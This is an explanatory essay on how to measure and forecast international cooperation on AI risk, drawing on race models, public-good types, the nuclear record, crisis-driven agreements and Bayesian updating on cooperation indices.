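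Liability law and regulation can correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They also compare two industries that tried to regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its members and impose real penalties, which changes the payoffs as well as the chance of detection.

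The factors also affect each other. When two companies are nearly level, each has more to gain from cheating, and because each knows this about the other, they trust each other less. Adding up five separate scores would therefore count the same rivalry twice.

Some of the data would be fairly easy to collect. As a rough test of exposure, a researcher could check whether customers, employees or investors left OpenAI and Anthropic for rivals during the weeks of delay in 2026. Short delays may do little harm because customers go on using existing models, so the results wouldn't show how much harm a year's pause would do. Shared upside could include joint safety research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends as a way to make the race less intense. The value of that research would depend on how much work each laboratory now duplicates, which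 only the laboratories know.

*T* and *P* are the hardest figures to get, because nobody has yet won an AI race or suffered the disaster it might cause. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Their paper analyzes more pessimistic cases, assuming that the first company gains at least moderately. Anyone using the five factors to forecast what companies will do would have to test that assumption first.

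All these measures also depend on telling cooperation from defection. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a stable arrangement in which the leading firm stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, while any firm behind it continues at full speed. An observer who classed every fast-moving company as a defector would wrongly think that the follower had broken the arrangement. Askell and colleagues add that a company may defect without meaning to. If it underestimates a danger and spends too little on safety, this may look the same to its rivals as cheating.

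## How much cooperation managing AI risk requires

A score alone can't show whether the world cooperates enough, because problems differ in how much cooperation they need. One country with a suitable rocket could save everyone from an asteroid alone. Ending smallpox required almost every country to take part, because the virus could spread again from any place where it survived. The Tragedy Index and the payoff measures measure how hard it is to get actors to cooperate, but not how many must cooperate.

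### Three kinds of public good

Protection from an asteroid or a disease is a public good, which means that everyone can enjoy it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* borrows a distinction from economics to sort existential risks by the cooperation they require:

- best-shot: the largest single effort decides the outcome, as in deflecting an asteroid
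- summation: the total effort decides, as in cutting greenhouse gas emissions
- weakest-link: the least careful actor decides, as when one country's research on biological weapons endangers everyone

Suppose five actors score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 10 out of 100 for their safety efforts. A year later the first four have each gained 10 points and the last has dropped to 0.

| Kind of public good | What decides the outcome | First year | Second year |
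|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | largest effort | 90 | 100 |
| Summation | total effort | 310 | 340 |
| Weakest-link | smallest effort | 10 | 0 |

The average rises from 62 to 68, so an index that reported only the average would show progress. But if this is a weakest-link problem, the world would have become more dangerous.

AI safety has elements of all three. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as a possible best-shot good. If one laboratory found a method that worked on advanced AI, every other laboratory could use it. But the discoverer might keep the method secret, because research that makes a system more reliable often makes it more capable too. A rival might also decline to use the method if it slowed training.

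The case for summation is that safety research and testing standards improve as more people contribute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. It argues that rivals can share some work, such as methods for evaluating risks, without losing much of their competitive edge. Blomquist and colleagues add that common standards need broad participation, since developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules.

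The weakest-link argument is that a dangerous system built anywhere could harm everyone. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is about 6%. If one of them becomes careless and its risk rises to 20%, the total rises to about 23%. Cutting the two careful developers' risk to zero would lower the total only to 20%, while bringing the careless one back to 2% would lower it to about 6%.

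This is the most persuasive argument for restraint, but it applies only to actors who can build a dangerous system. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, a reckless firm far behind the leader adds nothing to the danger. Cooperation among a small group of companies and two governments may therefore be enough today. The group will grow if chips become cheaper and training methods spread. If 20 developers each posed an independent 2% risk per year, the combined yearly risk would be about 33%.

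A world average is a poor guide to the cooperation needed to manage AI risk. An index that counts 193 governments equally gives the United States and China together about 1% of the weight, so if both fell from 60 points to zero, the average would drop by only 0.6 points. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global responsibility could dilute the responsibility of the few states and developers with the most influence.

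### What the nuclear record shows

People disagree about how far humanity can achieve the cooperation that managing AI risk requires, and much of the disagreement concerns nuclear weapons. In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) describes optimists, who observe that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, or set one off by accident, since 1945. Pessimists, including Shlegeris, point to the many near misses and to reckless projects such as the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even after the country's leaders had died. He found that the optimists tended to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, and the pessimists at roughly 40–80%.

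Shlegeris compares optimists and pessimists by asking who would have won bets made in 1945. He might have put the chance that nobody would fire a nuclear weapon at only 30%, so he would have lost that bet. But he thinks optimists would have given about a 5% chance to various reckless acts that he would have put at 30%, and many of those happened. If an optimist had put the chance of no nuclear weapon being fired at 90%, that outcome would favour the optimist by three to one (90% against 30%), while a single reckless act would favour the pessimist by six to one (30% against 5%). Together they would favour the pessimist by two to one.

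The result depends on who chooses the bets. A pessimist may remember the doomsday machines and forget the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which an optimist would have been more likely to predict. The optimist in Shlegeris's dialogue also objects that only the bet on peace is clearly connected to what people care about.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, develops the optimists' case in the comments on Shlegeris's post. He argues that if disasters often nearly happen but never quite do, something is probably preventing them, even if nobody knows what it is. This is the best reply to the argument from near misses, since a person or a safeguard stopped each one. Shah said, however, that he would change his mind substantially if COVID-19 turned out to have come from a biosecurity failure.

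Other commenters suspected survivorship bias. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so people will always find that humanity has survived. One of these commenters, Lukas Finnveden, worked through an example with two equally likely hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity handles danger well | 70% | 20% | 10% |
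| Humanity handles danger badly | 10% | 20% | 70% |

In ordinary reasoning, we compare the two figures in the first column. Since 70% is seven times 10%, the chance that humanity handles danger well rises from 50% to 87.5%. Under the "self-sampling assumption", people should instead reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone alive under each hypothesis. Nearly all of those people live in a world without a war under either hypothesis, so observing peace barely helps distinguish the two, and the chance rises only to 52%. Under the rival "self-indication assumption", a person's own existence also counts as evidence for the hypothesis with more people in it, which brings the chance back to 87.5%.

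The dispute between these assumptions matters much less if a nuclear war would have left many survivors, as both Shlegeris and Shah think likely. If the alternative to peace in the table were always a war that killed half of humanity, the self-sampling assumption would give 82%, close to the 87.5% from ordinary reasoning. Survivorship bias is therefore only a modest problem for judging how well humanity avoids nuclear wars that leave many survivors, though it is a serious one for judging how well humanity avoids extinction.

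The nuclear record would be an uncertain guide to AI even if people agreed on what it shows. A government that launches a nuclear missile expects retaliation, so it has a selfish reason not to launch, while a company that trains a stronger model expects to profit. Shlegeris's other examples, burning coal and running biological weapons programmes, are closer to AI because the countries involved also expected to gain, and they often carried on.

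Shlegeris sees no sign that people did better on nuclear weapons than on smaller problems, which counts against the optimist's reply that they would do better when the stakes were high. The race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also goes ahead however large the shared disaster would be. High stakes can still stop a race if holding back makes the disaster less likely.

### Why human ability might be close to the need

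Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has asked why humanity's ability to coordinate seems to be within a factor of ten of what AI safety requires. That ability could have been a thousand times too small, or so large that nobody would worry.

One answer is that humanity's ability to handle dangerous problems can't be very low, because it has survived, and is unlikely to be very high, because it has had close calls. Suppose one dangerous problem arises each year, its difficulty follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and disaster strikes whenever the difficulty exceeds humanity's ability. A close call is a problem whose difficulty is less than one point below that ability.

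| Humanity's ability | Chance of surviving 80 years | Close calls to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in a million | 27 |
| 2 | 16% | 11 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.7 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 0.003 |

People who have survived 80 years with a few close calls should suspect that their ability is around 2 or 3. People also pay more attention to problems near the limit of their ability. They stop discussing the ones they solve easily, and they may consider few hopeless.

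This explains why many past dangers seem to have been only just manageable, but it doesn't show that AI is one of them. The model assumes that AI comes from the same distribution as earlier problems, and AI could be far harder. The best reply to Wei Dai is that there may be no coincidence to explain. Nobody has measured the world's ability to cooperate or how much cooperation AI requires, and there is no common unit for comparing them. If half of experts thought the task easy and half thought it hopeless, averaging their views would suggest that ability and need were close, although none of the experts believed that.

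### Whether a few leaders could agree

Cooperation might be easier to achieve if only a few people have to agree. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI could be extremely dangerous, yet all keep building it. She asks what would stop them if they met and decided to pause together. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she doubts they have tried as hard as they could. They would also need China's leader, but she sees no obvious reason why he wouldn't talk to them or respond to incentives.

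Part of her argument looked stronger five months later. On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). If the leaders' feuds had been the main obstacle, the endorsements should have taken much longer.

But endorsing a slower pace doesn't make it happen. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to slowing down. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, says the world also lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately.

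The lack of tools is the most serious objection to Grace, because even leaders who sincerely want to pause need to know whether the others have done so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only when it deploys a system. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to keep both firms from racing. Four people can agree to pause over dinner, but they would still need a way to inspect each other's data centres. Their agreement also wouldn't commit Meta, whose chief executive is not among the four, or the Chinese laboratories.

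Grace is still right that having few decision-makers helps. A low cooperation score does not show whether an agreement is impossible or nobody has seriously tried to reach one.

### Agreement after a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, are much less hopeful about the present. They call binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible". The United States can regulate its companies on its own, so they see no incentive for it to accept international limits. They think China can't accept inspections that expose confidential models to outsiders. Many smaller countries want access to AI more than they want rules. Governments are also short of expertise and money. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies'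 2026 spending at $527 billion.

They argue that a crisis could change this quickly by making inaction worse than agreement. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 led to international safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and made banks hold more capital. The main economies had all suffered at once, their governments understood roughly what had gone wrong, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to act.

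Other crises changed international governance less. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no institution had the authority or a plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic governments acted separately, and they adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the World Health Organization declared an emergency.

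These cases show that a crisis can break a deadlock, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often that happens. An AI disaster might also make relations worse if each government blamed the other. The argument is weaker for existential risk because it depends on a disaster large enough to change governments' minds but small enough to leave them in control. If the first serious loss of control were permanent, governments could not negotiate afterwards.

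If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, a low score today is weak evidence about whether an agreement will eventually come. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a major AI crisis in the next five years, a 50% chance of agreement if one occurs, and a 7% chance if none does. The overall chance of agreement is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07, or about 20%, and three-quarters of that comes from the case where a crisis occurs. If a drop in everyday cooperation halved the 7% figure, the overall chance would fall only to about 17%.

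How well governments have prepared for a crisis is a better indicator of what would happen after one. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties that governments could adopt quickly, safety institutes with the power to act in an emergency, and private lines of communication between rivals. The US-China incident channel is one such preparation. Another is a memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces, which both governments agreed to sign in September, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Neither would raise a score of present cooperation much, but two worlds with the same low score could respond very differently to a disaster if only one had prepared.

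### Forecasting an agreement

Unlike an index, a forecast gives the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, so forecasters can combine everything they know about trust, payoffs and politics without weighting each by a fixed formula. Forecasts can also be scored against what happens. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance of an agreement gets a penalty of 0.04 if there is no agreement and 0.64 if there is one.

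One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Good forecasters show their skill over many questions, and they have few past AI agreements to practise on.

The probability depends heavily on what counts as an agreement. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The table shows whether the events of September to November 2026 would have settled three possible questions.

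| Question for forecasters | Would these events count? |
|---|---|
| Will the US and China announce a shared position on AI? | yes |
| Will they agree on rules that say what each side must do? | no |
| Will they accept binding limits on AI, with inspections? | no |

A forecaster could reasonably have given the first question a high probability and the last one a probability near zero. A single "chance of an AI agreement" does not show that difference, just as a count of treaties does not show their depth.

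### How far an index should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an agreement with binding limits, and then a cooperation index falls. How much the forecast should change depends on how often the index falls before agreements that succeed and before attempts that fail. If it falls in 80% of the cases where agreement fails and 60% of those where it succeeds, then out of 100 cases:

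- agreement succeeds in 20, and the index falls in 12 of them
- agreement fails in 80, and the index falls in 64 of them

The index falls in 76 cases, and 12 of those end in agreement, so the new probability of agreement is 12/76, or about 16%. The index often falls before successful agreements too, so the fall is only weak evidence against an agreement and can't justify giving up on one.

The next table starts from the same 20% each time and compares other kinds of evidence. All the percentages are illustrative.

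| Evidence | How often it appears before failure | How often it appears before success | New chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index falls | 80% | 60% | 16% |
| The index doesn't fall | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| The index falls, and agreements usually follow crises | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Both governments publish a draft that includes inspections | 2% | 30% | 79% |

A year without a fall is stronger evidence than a fall because it is rarer. The third row applies the argument of Wilkinson and colleagues. If the crises that lead to agreements also lower the index, it may fall as often before success as before failure, in which case a fall should not change the forecast. The draft treaty is by far the most informative, because governments that don't intend to reach an agreement would seldom publish a draft.

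Two falls in a row would lower the chance to about 12% if they were independent. They rarely are, because one event, such as a long trade dispute, can push an index down for several years. A forecaster who counted each year as independent evidence would become too pessimistic.

The figures of 80% and 60% would be guesses for any existing index. The Barometer's data begin in 2012, and the US and China have never had an agreement with binding limits on AI. A researcher could check how the index moved before agreements on trade or climate, but those may be poor models for an agreement on AI.

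An index also tends to lag the events it measures. The Barometer published in January 2026 covered 2024, so on the same schedule a drop in cooperation during 2026 would appear in January 2028. By then forecasters would have known about most of the events behind the drop for more than a year. Those who had already lowered their forecasts in response should not lower them again when the index falls.
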